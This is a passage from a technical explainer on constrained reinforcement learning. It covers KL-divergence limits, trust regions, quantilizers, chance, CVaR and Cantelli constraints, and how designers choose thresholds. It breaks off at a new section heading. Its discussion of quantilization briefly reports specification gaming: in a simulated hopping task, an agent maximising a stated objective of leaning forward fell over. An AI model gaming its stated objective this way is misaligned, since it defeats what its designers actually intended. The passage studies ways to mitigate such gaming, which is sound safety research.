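A limit that can bind translates into a minimum effective number of actions. A policy that chooses equally among m of its n actions is ln(n/m) nats from uniform, so a limit of d requires a policy to be spread over the equivalent of at least n·e^−d equally likely actions. For a joystick with eight directions and a neutral position, a limit of 1.5 nats requires the equivalent of at least 9 × 0.223 ≈ 2 actions. An agent could satisfy it by using two actions almost exclusively, or by choosing one action 86% of the time and dividing the remaining 14% equally among the other eight,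 so this limit may not produce varied behaviour. A limit of ln 2 ≈ 0.69 nats would require the equivalent of at least half the actions, whatever their number.

### One state in a hundred

The calculations so far assume a single decision, but the metric for a whole policy averages over states. Kwa and colleagues, for instance, average over the states the trained policy visits.

A limit of 0.1 nats on this average permits a divergence of 10 nats in one state in a hundred if the policy matches the reference in the other 99. For a driving policy, that one state might be the one with a pedestrian in the road. A divergence of 10 nats lets the policy always take an action that the reference takes with probability e^−10, or 1 in 22,026. If the 0.1-nat limit applied to each state separately, the policy couldn't take that action with probability above 2% in any state.

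The trained policy also affects which states go into the average. If it spends twice as long in situations where it copies the reference, such as waiting at a red light, the measured divergence falls by nearly half, even though it behaves the same way when the light turns green.

### Budgets per step and per episode

The KL divergence between two policies' distributions over whole episodes is the sum of the expected divergences at each step, by the chain rule. The environment adds nothing to this sum because it responds to a given action in the same way under both policies. A limit of 0.1 nats per step over 100 steps therefore allows 10 nats per episode, which is enough to make an outcome certain when its probability under the reference policy was 1 in 22,026.

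A small divergence at each step can add up to a large change in behaviour over an episode. Suppose the reference robot steps left with probability 0.905 and right with probability 0.095, and the trained robot always steps left. The divergence at each step is ln(1/0.905) ≈ 0.1 nats, and a single step would look unremarkable because the reference robot usually steps left too. But if a cliff lies 100 steps to the left and each episode lasts 100 steps, the trained robot reaches it every time, while the reference robot reaches it in only about one episode in 22,000.

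Setting the limit on the whole episode prevents this. If the total may not exceed 0.1 nats, the table of ceilings applies to any event at any point in the episode, and the probability of falling from the cliff can rise from one in a million to at most 1.2%. This limit is much stricter at each step, allowing an average of 0.001 nats per step over 100 steps and less in longer episodes.

Language models write one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each token is a step, so a response can have thousands of steps. In the example from Kwa and colleagues, the hypothetical policy was 13.35 nats from the chatbot per response. Their search for the string used a length of 133 tokens, so the same policy is only about 0.1 nats away per token. A reader who sees "0.1 nats" in a paper on language models therefore needs to know whether the distance is per token or per response.

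Researchers have run into the same problem with trust regions, which are limits on how far one update may move a policy from the version that generated its training data. Beyond some distance, the data no longer give a reliable estimate of whether the update is an improvement. Mao and colleagues consider a limit of δ on the total variation distance at every token. If the final reward lies between −1 and 1 and the response has T tokens, the true improvement is at least the estimated improvement minus

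2T(T − 1)δ².

For 1,000 tokens and δ = 0.01 this is about 200, but the estimated improvement can't exceed 2Tδ, or 20, so the bound can't guarantee any improvement. The same happens whenever responses are longer than about 1/δ tokens, or 100 in this case. *Trust Region Masking for Long-Horizon LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also finds that the classical error bounds grow with the square of the length. It derives bounds that grow more slowly, one of them linearly, and recommends excluding from training any response that exceeds the limit, instead of treating each token separately. *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) derives two bounds, and the one based on average divergence is tighter for long responses than the one based on the largest divergence.

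Mao and colleagues argue that a uniform limit per token is also badly distributed, because changing an early token alters the context for every token after it. Their method sets stricter limits near the start of a response. It also requires the weighted average divergence of the tokens so far to stay below a second threshold at every point, so a response that has already drifted has less room to deviate at the next token.

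If the second threshold is half the first, the subtracted term in the example halves to 100 and the largest possible estimated improvement halves to 10, so the subtracted term is still far larger. The budget also limits an average, so the total it permits still grows in proportion to length. The case for the method is therefore mainly empirical. Mao and colleagues tested it with language models of several sizes, and it achieved the best average scores of the methods they compared on three years of a mathematics competition.

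### Fixed and moving references

A trust region's reference moves because each updated policy becomes the starting point for the next update. *Noise Space Learning for VLA Adaptation* (Lu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives a short calculation showing how little a series of per-update limits constrains the total distance.

Suppose the policy draws a vector of numbers from a normal distribution with variance 1 in every direction, and each update moves the mean by v. The KL divergence between two such distributions is half the squared distance between their means. One update is therefore ‖v‖²/2 from the last, but after K updates in the same direction the mean has moved by Kv, and the divergence from the start is

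‖Kv‖²/2 = K² ‖v‖²/2.

The same limit on each update allows very different total distances from the starting policy. At 0.03 nats per update, the conservative limit that Durugkar and colleagues used, 100 updates in the same direction end 100² × 0.03 = 300 nats from the start. If every update is at right angles to all the others, the total is only 3 nats, which is the sum of the individual updates. If the updates alternate between opposite directions, the policy ends where it began.

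Their reference was a slowly updated copy of the agent, which slows this drift. Suppose the copy moves 1% of the way towards the policy after each update. If the policy moves at a steady speed, the copy settles 99 updates behind it, so keeping the gap within 0.03 nats limits each update to about a hundredth of the size allowed before. The policy then needs around 10,000 updates to get 300 nats away, which is not much protection in a run of many thousands of updates.

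Limiting divergence from a reference policy limits the total change in behaviour only if the reference is fixed. Lu and colleagues had a natural fixed reference when they adapted a robot control model that turns random noise into arm movements. They left the model unchanged and added a small network to choose the noise, which would otherwise come from a standard normal distribution. By the data-processing inequality, the distribution of movements can't diverge from the original model's by more than the chosen noise diverges from the standard normal.

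In one run on a real robot, Lu and colleagues limited each noise coordinate to values between −5 and 5. By the end of the recorded training segment, the largest value in a batch was 4.96. A standard normal variable falls that far from zero less than once in a million draws, so a limit of five standard deviations restricts very little. The arm made unintended contact with the table during this run. They also warn that no formula converts a limit on noise into a limit on collisions or force, so even a strict limit would need testing on the robot.

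### Capping the ratio of probabilities

KL divergence can stay small even when a rare event becomes many times more likely, because it multiplies the logarithm of the relative increase by the event's new probability, which may still be small. A designer who worries mainly about rare events can limit the relative increase directly.

Jessica Taylor's quantilizer, published in 2016, limits how far an agent's behaviour can move from a base distribution over actions, such as the actions a person might take. It ranks the actions by expected utility and picks at random from the top share q. *New paper* (2015), an announcement by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Taylor worked, describes the result as a compromise between a human and a maximiser. The agent imitates the base distribution when q = 1 and, as q approaches zero, picks the best action that has any probability under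 that distribution.

Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, sets out the property that matters. Let D(a) be the base probability of action a and Q(a) the quantilizer's. An action inside the top share keeps its base probability divided by q, so that the probabilities again sum to 1. An action on the boundary gets at most that, and an action below it gets zero. Hence

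Q(a) ≤ D(a) / q

for every action, and adding up over actions gives the same bound for every event. With q = 0.1, nothing can become more than ten times as likely as it was.

A limit on expected harm follows in one line. Let h(a) be the harm done by action a, which may be unknown but is never negative. Then

Σ Q(a) h(a) ≤ Σ ( D(a) / q ) h(a) = (1/q) Σ D(a) h(a).

The quantilizer's expected harm is at most 1/q times that of the base distribution, a guarantee that a KL limit doesn't give. If a human driver causes an average of £2 of damage per trip, a 0.1-quantilizer based on that driver causes at most £20 on average. The designer doesn't need to know which actions are harmful or how harmful they are, and the bound holds even if harm is heavy-tailed, as long as the base average is finite.

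The contrast is clearest at equal distance. Unless an action straddles the boundary, a 0.1-quantilizer is ln 10 ≈ 2.3 nats from its base distribution. The table compares what it can do with what a KL limit of 2.3 nats would permit:

| Probability under the base distribution | Ceiling for a 0.1-quantilizer | Ceiling under a 2.3-nat KL limit |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10% | 64% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.1% | 32% |
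| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 20% |

The cap limits rare good actions as strictly as rare bad ones. If a person would think of an excellent plan once in a million attempts, the 0.1-quantilizer carries it out at most once in 100,000. By MIRI's account, no strategy with the same guarantee on cost does better, but this may not satisfy a designer who wants the system to find solutions that people wouldn't. The guarantee is also relative to the base distribution, so it offers less protection if that distribution is based on a careless driver.

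Carey shows that the bound on harm weakens if an action's unmodelled effects can be good as well as bad. Suppose 90% of a demonstrator's actions have an unmodelled benefit of 5 and the other 10% do harm of 55, for an average loss of only 1 (0.9 × 5 − 0.1 × 55 = −1). If the harmful tenth ranks highest on the stated objective, a 0.1-quantilizer chooses only from that tenth and loses 55 each time, not the 10 obtained by multiplying the average loss by ten. If unmodelled benefits have no upper limit, only pure imitation has any guarantee.

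Ratio caps also compound over repeated decisions. A quantilizer that makes two independent decisions with q = 0.1 can make a particular pair of actions 100 times as likely, and after six decisions the factor is a million. This matters when harm depends on a combination of actions, as it did for the robot that kept stepping left, even though that robot never made a step more than 1.105 times as likely. Compounding does little damage when each decision causes a separate harm, because each harm still grows at most tenfold. MIRI lists repeated games among the settings where ordinary quantilizers behave badly. One remedy is to rank whole episodes or policies instead of single actions, so that the factor of 1/q applies only once.

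PPO, one of the algorithms that Durugkar and colleagues compared with theirs, also works with probability ratios. A common setting removes the incentive to change the probability of a sampled action by more than 20% in one update. But the reference policy changes between updates, so 100 successive increases of 20% could multiply a probability by about 83 million. Mao and colleagues add that such a rule restricts rare tokens heavily and common ones lightly. Raising a token's probability from 0.01% to 0.013% exceeds the limit, while raising another's from 60% to 70% does not, although the second change moves over 3,000 times as much probability. This is a defect if the aim is to keep the whole update small, but a designer who wants rare events to stay rare would want this behaviour if the reference stayed fixed.

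Carey tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks in which the stated objective differed from the real one. In one task, the agent controlled a hopping robot. The stated objective was to lean forward, and the real one was to travel forward without falling. The quantilizers imitated only the best-scoring share of demonstrations recorded by people. On all three tasks, they did better on the real objective than an agent trained to maximise the stated one. In the hopping task, that agent leaned forward and fell over.

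Plain imitation was harder to beat. A 0.01-quantilizer did much better than imitation at hopping, but quantilizers did somewhat worse at driving a car up a hill and at video pinball. Of these three tasks, the theoretical guarantee applied only to pinball. Carey's quantilizers were networks trained on a finite set of demonstrations (380 for pinball), so they only approximated the distribution Q. Approximation errors can give an action more than 1/q times its base probability, even if no demonstrator ever took that action.

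## What can a limit on the average hide?

A policy can stay within a limit on its average divergence and still depart far from the reference in one state out of a hundred. The standard CMDP has the same weakness with costs, because it limits the expected cost of an episode but not how much the cost varies between episodes.

Suppose the threshold is an average of 25 unsafe steps per 1,000-step episode. An even policy has exactly 25 unsafe steps in every episode. An erratic policy has none in 39 of every 40 episodes and is unsafe at all 1,000 steps of the other. Both average 25, so both are feasible.

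For single episodes, the threshold guarantees only what Markov's inequality gives. If the cost C is never negative, episodes that reach a level x add at least x·P(C ≥ x) to the average, so

P(C ≥ x) ≤ E[C] / x.

With an average of 25, at most 10% of episodes can reach 250 and at most 2.5% can reach 1,000. The erratic policy is exactly at the second of these bounds. Other measures separate the two policies:

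| Measure | Even policy | Erratic policy |
|---|---|---|
| Average unsafe steps per episode | 25 | 25 |
| Episodes with any unsafe step | 100% | 2.5% |
| Episodes with more than 25 unsafe steps | 0% | 2.5% |
| Average of the worst 10% of episodes | 25 | 250 |
| Average plus three standard deviations | 25 | 493 |

Which policy is safer depends on how harm is measured. If a single unsafe step spoils an episode, as when a laboratory robot touches a sterile sample, the even policy spoils every episode and the erratic policy spoils one in forty. If harm grows steeply with time spent in danger, the erratic policy is worse.

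Limits on average cost are popular because they are convenient. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) points out that expected cost has the same structure as expected reward. This lets the Lagrangian method use ordinary RL algorithms. Limiting the average may also make very bad episodes rarer, but *BCPPO* (2026) notes that it doesn't specify how the worst episodes behave.

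### Episode totals and discounted sums

Even the average can be ambiguous, because the cost can be summed with or without discounting. Lim and Yoo (2026), in *Accelerating Safe Reinforcement Learning with Massive Parallelism*, note that many safe-RL tasks state the threshold as a plain total over an episode, while the theory usually discounts future costs. The threshold has to be on the same scale as the cost it limits. With γ = 0.99, the discount weights over a 1,000-step episode add up to about 100, so 25 evenly spread unsafe steps with a cost of 1 each have a discounted cost of about 0.025 × 100 = 2.5. A programmer who mistakenly compares the discounted cost with 25 allows about 250 unsafe steps per episode.

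Changing the threshold to 2.5 corrects the scale only if costs are spread evenly over the episode. The discounted cost of the 25 unsafe steps is 22.2 if they all come at the start and about 0.001 if they all come at the end. A policy could be safe for the first 367 steps, unsafe for the remaining 633, and still meet a discounted limit of 2.5. A designer who cares about the episode total should therefore add up costs without discounting, which is possible whenever episodes end.

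### Limiting the probability of a bad episode

A chance constraint limits the share of episodes whose cost exceeds some level ℓ:

P(C > ℓ) ≤ ε.

A chance constraint has two thresholds, a cost limit ℓ and a limit ε on the probability that an episode's cost exceeds ℓ. The value at risk is the smallest cost that at most a share ε of episodes exceed, so the same constraint can be stated as a limit of ℓ on the value at risk. In robotics, the event is often a single collision or any departure from a set of safe states. Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026) stress in *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* that limiting the probability of such an event during an episode is not equivalent to limiting an expected cumulative cost.

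An expected-cost limit can imply a chance constraint. Wachi and colleagues prove that the probability of at least one unsafe step is no greater than the expected number of unsafe steps. A limit of 0.01 expected unsafe steps therefore ensures that at most 1% of episodes contain an unsafe step, but a limit of 25 gives no useful bound because a probability can't exceed 1. When unsafe steps come in runs, the limit is stricter than the chance constraint requires. If a robot that enters a hazard always stays there for 50 steps, a limit of 0.01 allows it to enter in only one episode in 5,000.

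Changing the cost function converts a limit on the average exactly into a limit on the violation rate. The new cost is 1 at the step where the running total of the original cost first exceeds ℓ, and 0 at every other step. Its expected total per episode equals the fraction of episodes that violate the limit. Any CMDP algorithm can limit this fraction, provided the policy receives the running total as an extra input.

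The drawback is that most episodes then involve no violation. If 1% of episodes violate the limit, a batch of 1,000 has only about ten that show what causes violations. Formal guarantees need far more data. Mestres and colleagues derive a number of episodes per update that keeps the true violation probability near its limit throughout training. For an estimation margin of 0.01 and a 1% chance of failure per update, their formula gives about 120,000 episodes just to estimate the constraint's value. Estimating its gradient takes a number of episodes that grows with the size of the policy network. They acknowledge that their own robot experiments don't meet all of the theory's assumptions.

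Estimating a probability also requires the costs of whole episodes. Lim and Yoo work with simulators that run many environments at once and update the policy after short segments, often before any episode has finished. They estimate the average episode cost by adding up segments from different stages of different episodes. This works because the average of a sum is the sum of the averages, but probabilities of large totals don't add up this way. If the even policy's unsafe steps fall at random times, both policies have a 2.5% chance of being unsafe at any given step, so single steps from different episodes can't distinguish them.

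A chance constraint doesn't limit how severe violations are. If it requires that at most 2% of episodes exceed 25 unsafe steps, a policy can take 1,000 unsafe steps in one episode out of fifty and still satisfy it.

### Limiting the worst share of episodes

Conditional value at risk (CVaR) takes severity into account by averaging over the worst share ε of episodes. In the notation of *Safe Langevin Soft Actor Critic* (2026),

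CVaR_ε(C) = (1/ε) ∫ F⁻¹(τ) dτ, with τ running from 1 − ε to 1,

where F⁻¹(τ) is the level that a share τ of episodes stay at or below. When ε = 1, this is the ordinary average.

A limit of 25 on the average cost of the worst 10% of episodes means that at most 10% of episodes exceed 25, since otherwise every episode in the worst 10% would be above the limit. It also keeps the average of the worst 1% to 250 or less, because their total cost can't exceed that of the worst 10%. The guarantee is weaker for rarer events, and one episode in a thousand could still be unsafe throughout.

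*Efficient Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Trust Region Conditional Value at Risk* (2023) cites two CVaR-limiting methods that violated constraints less often than methods that limit expected cost. But when a method estimates CVaR directly from samples, only the worst episodes in a batch affect the estimate. With ε = 2%, that is 20 episodes in a batch of 1,000. *BCPPO* notes that the noise in the resulting gradients can grow in proportion to 1/ε.

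### Average plus a multiple of the standard deviation

A third way to restrict bad episodes is to require that

μ + kσ ≤ ℓ,

where μ is the average episode cost, σ is its standard deviation and k is a number the designer chooses. Every episode with a non-zero cost contributes to the estimates of μ and σ. Cantelli's inequality then limits the share of episodes that reach ℓ, whatever the shape of the cost distribution.

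To derive it, let X = C − μ, which has mean zero and variance σ², and take any λ > 0 and u ≥ 0. If X ≥ λ, then (X + u)² ≥ (λ + u)². Applying Markov's inequality to the squared quantity gives

P(X ≥ λ) ≤ E[(X + u)²] / (λ + u)² = (σ² + u²) / (λ + u)².

The right-hand side is smallest when u = σ²/λ, and it is then σ²/(σ² + λ²). Setting λ = kσ leaves

P(C ≥ μ + kσ) ≤ 1 / (1 + k²).

If the average cost plus three standard deviations is no higher than the limit, at most 10% of episodes reach the limit. Guaranteeing at most 2% takes seven standard deviations. These are the tightest bounds possible from the mean and variance alone, but they are cautious for most distributions. If costs followed a normal distribution, about 1.3 standard deviations would be enough for 10% and 2.1 for 2%.

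Some methods assume normality and use a smaller multiple. *Imitate the Good and Avoid the Bad* (2023) estimates CVaR by adding σ·φ(Φ⁻¹(ε))/ε to the cost, where φ and Φ are the density and cumulative distribution of a standard normal variable. Its experiments used ε = 0.5, which adds 0.8 standard deviations. This is a mild requirement because it concerns the worst half of episodes.

The original two-route delivery robot, with its limit of 0.1 per trip, shows how much reward each form can cost. Each trip is an episode, and it costs 1 by the short route and nothing by the long one:

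| Requirement | Most trips by the short route | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|
| Average cost at most 0.1 | 10% | 6.40 |
| At most 10% of trips cost more than 0.1 | 10% | 6.40 |
| Average of the worst 10% of trips at most 0.1 | 1% | 6.04 |
| Average plus three standard deviations at most 0.1 | 0.11% | 6.004 |
| No trip costs more than 0.1 | 0% | 6.00 |

For a given cost limit and violation probability, every policy that meets the Cantelli requirement also meets the CVaR limit, and every policy that meets the CVaR limit also meets the chance constraint. There may therefore be a policy that meets the chance constraint but none that meets the stricter requirements.

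### Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization

Tangri and Calliess (2026), in *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization*, built a training algorithm on this inequality and named it Canary. It extends Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO), which looks for the best reward at each update while limiting both the predicted expected cost and the KL divergence from the current policy. Canary adds the requirement

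(1/ε − 1)σ² ≤ (ℓ − μ)²,

which is Cantelli's bound rearranged, and keeps the requirement that μ ≤ ℓ.

RL algorithms estimate sums of per-step costs, but a variance isn't such a sum. Tangri and Calliess therefore rewrite the square of an episode's cost as a sum. If yₜ is the total before step t and cₜ is the new cost, step t increases the square by cₜ² + 2yₜcₜ (ignoring discounting). For three unsafe steps that cost 1 each, the increases are 1, 3 and 5, which add up to 9, the square of the total cost. The policy needs the running total as an input, and a critic can then predict the expected square like any other cost. When no nearby policy is predicted to meet both the average-cost limit and the Cantelli requirement, Canary first reduces the average cost if it is too high, and otherwise works on the Cantelli requirement.

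They compared Canary with four other methods in three simulated tasks. EcoAnt is a four-legged robot that should run fast on a limited battery, PointGoal is a robot that must reach targets while avoiding hazards, and IcyLake is a small grid with icy tiles to avoid. In every task, at most 2% of episodes were supposed to exceed the cost limit. Each cell below gives the share of episodes over the limit, the share of 30 training runs that averaged 2% or less, and the average reward, all over the second half of training:

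| Method | EcoAnt | PointGoal | IcyLake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canary | 0.2%, 100%, 81 | 1.1%, 87%, 4.0 | 1.6%, 87%, 0.67 |
| CPO with a direct probability limit | 3.0%, 0%, 203 | 6.0%, 0%, 12.1 | 4.1%, 7%, 0.96 |
| CPO with a CVaR limit | 3.8%, 0%, 123 | 1.5%, 87%, 6.4 | 2.0%, 53%, 0.93 |
| PPO with a CVaR limit | 4.8%, 3%, 48 | 4.5%, 47%, 7.3 | 35.4%, 0%, 1.0 |
| PPO with no limit | 69.4%, 0%, 1,321 | 51.2%, 0%, 69.0 | 30.8%, 0%, 1.0 |

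Canary had the lowest violation rate in each task. According to the abstract, it was the only method that reliably satisfied the constraint in every environment, although eight of its 90 runs were over 2%. On PointGoal, CPO with a CVaR limit had as many compliant runs as Canary and a higher average reward, but the rewards varied too much between runs to establish a real difference.

Canary earned only about 6% of the unconstrained reward on EcoAnt and PointGoal. Some of this loss comes from the 2% limit and some from the conservatism of Cantelli's inequality, but the experiment can't separate the two because the best reward at exactly 2% is unknown. In a separate IcyLake experiment with different probability limits, violation rates settled at a quarter to a half of the allowed rate.

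No run on EcoAnt or PointGoal met the Cantelli requirement. The average cost was typically 6.1 standard deviations below the limit on EcoAnt and 5.0 on PointGoal, but a 2% guarantee requires seven. At those distances, Cantelli's inequality allows violation rates of 2.6% and 3.8%. The actual rates averaged 0.2% and 1.1%, so most runs stayed within 2% only because the bound was loose. If costs were normally distributed, the rates would have been around one in a billion on EcoAnt and one in ten million on PointGoal. Costs in these tasks therefore have much heavier tails than a normal distribution, which is a reason to distrust limits that assume normality at small ε.

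Canary's data advantage also depends on how costs are distributed. If at most a fraction ε of episodes incur any cost, its estimates rely on as few episodes as CVaR's. It therefore suits costs such as energy use or frequent minor contacts better than rare crashes. The theory also assumes that a few extreme episodes don't dominate the estimates. Suppose nearly every episode has a cost of 10, but one in 10,000 has a cost of 1,000. About nine in ten batches of 1,000 episodes will contain no high-cost episodes, so their estimated variance will be zero.

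### Limits at every state

A CMDP also averages over starting states. If a robot starts beside a staircase in 1% of episodes, it could fall in every one of them and still meet a 1% limit on falls, provided it never falls in the other episodes. Averaging a language model's cost over prompts can likewise hide high costs on a few prompts. *Uniformly constrained reinforcement learning* (Lee, Sedwards and Czarnecki, 2023) instead sets one cap on the probability of reaching forbidden states and applies it to every state separately.

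A cap that must hold from every position is much harder to satisfy. If every action beside the staircase carries a 5% risk of falling, no policy can meet a 1% cap from there, however rarely the robot is in that position. Learning can also become unstable, because the safety of an action depends on what the policy does next. In an example from Lee and colleagues, going left is within the cap if the policy goes right from then on, but not if it keeps going left. A naive method that checks each action against its latest policy can keep switching between left and right. Their stable method avoids this but produces conservative policies, so they also propose a less conservative heuristic.

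### No violation with probability one

The strictest form requires that the cost never exceeds a budget Δ, except in events of probability zero:

P(C ≤ Δ) = 1.

Castellano, Min and colleagues (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints*, show that when a limit must hold with certainty, the policy must keep track of how much of its budget remains. In their example, going left brings both reward and damage, and going right ends the episode. With a damage budget of Δ, the best policy goes left Δ times and then right. A policy without memory can't count how many times it has gone left, so the only such policy that is certain to comply goes right immediately and gets the lowest return.

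An expected-cost limit allows a very different policy. Suppose each move left brings one unit of reward and one of damage, and the limit is 5. On average, a memoryless policy that goes left with probability 5/6 causes 5 units of damage and earns as much as the policy that counts. But its damage exceeds 5 units in a third of episodes and 20 units in about 2%.

Castellano and colleagues determine which actions are safe by calculating the smallest remaining budget with which the agent can be sure to comply. The calculation uses the worst possible outcome, however unlikely. If every route carries a one-in-a-billion risk of damage, a budget of zero is infeasible, and the designer must instead choose a positive limit on the probability of damage. Learning which outcomes are possible from experience is also difficult, because a long run of trials without damage doesn't prove that damage is impossible.

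Wachi and colleagues find that requirements of this kind usually increase safety and reduce reward. Ready-made software supports both expected-cost limits and total-cost budgets that hold with probability one, but most of the algorithms in their survey are for expected cost.

### When the average is the right measure

An average is the right measure when costs add up over many episodes and each unit does the same harm whenever it occurs. For example, if the 25 units per episode were electricity used by a factory, the even and erratic policies would produce nearly the same annual bill. Over 10,000 episodes, the erratic policy's average would usually be within about 3 units of 25. A tail limit would make the factory give up output to prevent episodes of high use that do no extra harm.

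Tessler and colleagues limited average torque, which makes sense if parts wear gradually and in proportion to torque. But if one severe overload can break a gear, the average is the wrong measure, and the designer could add a separate limit on the probability of an overload.

A limit on average energy use is unsuitable when each episode has its own supply. Suppose the electric car that Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez describe uses 80% of a full charge on half of its trips to the charging station and would need 120% on the other half. Its average need is one full charge, so it meets an expected-cost limit of one charge even though it runs out of power on half of its trips.

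## How should the threshold be chosen?

The designer has to choose the threshold, because the mathematics of a CMDP rules out only values that are impossible to satisfy or have no effect. For the delivery robot with its original two routes, any value between 0 and 1 is still possible. There are several ways to choose one, which differ mostly in what the designer has to know beforehand.

### Measuring an unconstrained policy first

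One way to choose a threshold is to train without the constraint first, to see what range of costs to expect. According to Roy and colleagues, Zhang and colleagues did this with PPO for simulated robots in 2020, then picked thresholds with that range in mind. This takes one extra training run and shows whether a limit is likely to bind. For instance, it would show that Tessler and colleagues' walker didn't need its torque limit.

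The unconstrained cost shows what a policy does when only reward counts, which is poor evidence of what it should be allowed to do. Suppose a designer sets the threshold at half the unconstrained cost. If the delivery robot's short route crossed two flower beds instead of one, its unconstrained cost would double, and so would the threshold. The unconstrained run also does all the damage the designer hopes to prevent, so it should be done in a simulator. It finds only the upper end of the useful range of thresholds. Finding the lower end takes another run, which minimises the cost and ignores the reward.

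### Stating a tolerable rate

Roy and colleagues wanted to avoid the preliminary run. With an indicator cost, the threshold is the share of steps on which an event may occur, so a designer can set it before any training. A limit of 10% is meaningful for any event, but a limit of 10 on an arbitrary cost is hard to interpret without knowing typical costs.

Indicators are also easy to reverse. To encourage a behaviour instead of discouraging it, the designer counts the steps on which it doesn't happen and limits their number. Flipping the sign of an ordinary penalty for the same purpose may lead the agent to prolong episodes to collect more bonuses, whereas penalties can lead it to end episodes early.

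The designer still has to define the event carefully. Ubisoft, the games company behind the work, suggests a 10% limit on jumping, so that a character can jump when necessary but not constantly. If a jump lasts ten steps, a character that jumps once every 100 steps is in the air for 10% of steps but starts a jump on only 1%. In their experiments, Roy and colleagues counted time off the ground and allowed 40%.

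To show what the alternative involves, they searched for penalty weights that would produce the behaviour they wanted. They used the game task with its three requirements on the marker, the lava and the energy supply. They tried seven weights for each requirement, from a tenth of the scale of the main reward to ten times that scale, and trained one agent for every combination:

| Requirements | Training runs | Result |
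|---|---|---|
| Marker | 7 | Every agent met the requirement, and many also navigated well |
| Marker and lava | 49 | Two agents met both requirements and navigated well |
| Marker, lava and energy | 343 | No agent met all three and navigated well |

The two successful pairs of weights were 0.1 for the marker and 2 for lava, and 0.25 for the marker and 1 for lava. Neither pair would have been easy to guess. Each run lasted three million steps, so the largest search took about a billion steps in total.

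The search tried weights spaced about a factor of two apart, so a finer grid might have found suitable ones, as might longer runs. But each new requirement multiplies the number of runs by seven, while a designer who uses thresholds only has to specify one more rate.

A stated rate can also work on a physical robot. In *Value constrained model-free continuous control* (2019), Bohez, Abdolmaleki and colleagues trained a robot arm to reach for targets behind obstacles while keeping a cube in its gripper visible to a camera 95% of the time. Episodes lasted 30 seconds, so the limit allowed 1.5 seconds out of sight per episode. Training concentrated on visibility until the arm met the limit, and its reaching improved only after that.

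The approach is less practical for very rare events. Roy and colleagues updated their multipliers from batches of 2,000 steps, in which a 1% limit corresponds to 20 steps. If the public would tolerate one serious collision a year across a fleet of 10,000 cars that each make ten trips a day, the limit is about one in 36 million trips. Almost every training batch would contain no collisions, whether the policy was within the limit or a hundred times over it. The designer would have to limit something more common, such as driving too close to the car in front, and estimate how often that leads to a collision.

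### Several limits at once

Rates that are reasonable individually may be very hard to learn together. Roy and colleagues added limits on speeding (1% of steps) and time off the ground (40%) to the original three. Their agent could reach the goal under any one of the five limits after three million training steps. With all five in force, it learned to obey the limits but had not learned to reach the goal after ten million steps. It had settled into a trivial behaviour that satisfied every limit, and almost any departure from that behaviour violated at least one of them.

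The researchers had made this problem worse while trying to stabilize training. They rescaled the multipliers, which could otherwise grow without limit, so that the weights on the constraints and the reward always added up to 1. When an agent struggled to meet five constraints, this left almost no weight on its reward.

They fixed the failure by adding a constraint that required the agent to reach its goal in 99% of episodes. This ruled out policies that obeyed every other rule but never reached the goal, which pushed training through rule-breaking policies on the way to better ones. Learning was faster still when they weighted the ordinary reward by this constraint's multiplier for as long as the multiplier was larger than the reward's usual weight, because the reward increases with any progress towards the goal, while the success constraint measures only arrival. The final agents reached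 the goal and met all five limits.

The same method worked with four limits in a much larger game world with buildings and uneven ground, after up to 50 million training steps. There Roy and colleagues required success in only 80% of episodes, but cut the time allowed in lava to 0.1%. They chose the rates themselves in both worlds. The experiments show that training can meet such rates, but don't show that players would prefer them.

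Even when a designer states rates in advance, the rates may be incompatible, or meeting them may reduce reward far more than expected. The right rate may also change after training. Research since 2022 has made progress on both problems.

### Pricing each relaxation

In 2023, Hounie and colleagues proposed resilient constrained learning, which lets training loosen a limit at a price. Ding and colleagues applied the idea to reinforcement learning in the same year. *A Constrained Optimization Perspective of Unrolled Transformers* (2026) sets out the method of Hounie and colleagues. In the notation of CMDPs, training looks for a policy π and a relaxation u ≥ 0 that

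maximise J_R(π) − (β/2)u² subject to J_C(π) ≤ d + u.

The designer chooses the starting limit d and a weight β for the penalty on relaxing it. Once the limit has been relaxed by u, relaxing it slightly further raises the reward by λ per unit, where λ is the constraint's Lagrange multiplier, and raises the penalty by βu per unit. The best relaxation makes these two rates equal, which gives u = λ/β.

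For the delivery robot with two routes, λ is 4. If d = 0.1 and β = 40, the relaxation is 0.1, so the robot trains with a limit of 0.2 and earns 6.8 instead of 6.4. If β = 400, the relaxation is only 0.01. The original limit returns as β goes to infinity, as *Every Sample Counts* (2026) notes for a version used to fine-tune language models.

The method also works when the limit can't be met. When the gardeners extended the flower bed, a strict limit of 0.1 made the multiplier grow without bound. Suppose the long route now has a cost of 0.2 and the short route still costs 1. With β = 400, the multiplier stops growing at 40, the limit rises to 0.2 and the robot takes the long route. The designer can see from u how far the best compromise exceeds the stated limit.

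People are bad at predicting which limits a system can meet without losing too much performance. *Loss Shaping Constraints for Long-Term Time Series Forecasting* (2024) explains why this is so for models that predict several time steps ahead and have a limit on the error at each step. The effect of tightening one limit depends on the model, the data and the learning algorithm in ways that are hard to work out beforehand.

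A designer may prefer to relax a few constraints a lot and leave the others strict. *Everywhere Learning* (2026) does this for problems with a separate constraint on every example, by adding a fixed penalty per unit of relaxation. This is equivalent to capping each multiplier at that penalty. With a single constraint, the result can be either no relaxation or full relaxation. The delivery robot's limit stays at 0.1 if the penalty per unit is above 4, but if it is below 4, the limit rises to 1 and the robot takes the short route on every trip. Penalizing the square of the relaxation avoids such jumps because each further unit adds a larger penalty than the last.

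Either way, the designer has to compare harm with reward again, which the threshold was meant to make unnecessary. If the delivery company doubles every reward, the multiplier doubles to 8, and with β = 40 the robot's limit rises from 0.2 to 0.3, even though nothing about the flowers has changed. Relaxation therefore suits preferences that the designer would trade for reward, but usually not legal limits.

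### Raising an allowance from zero

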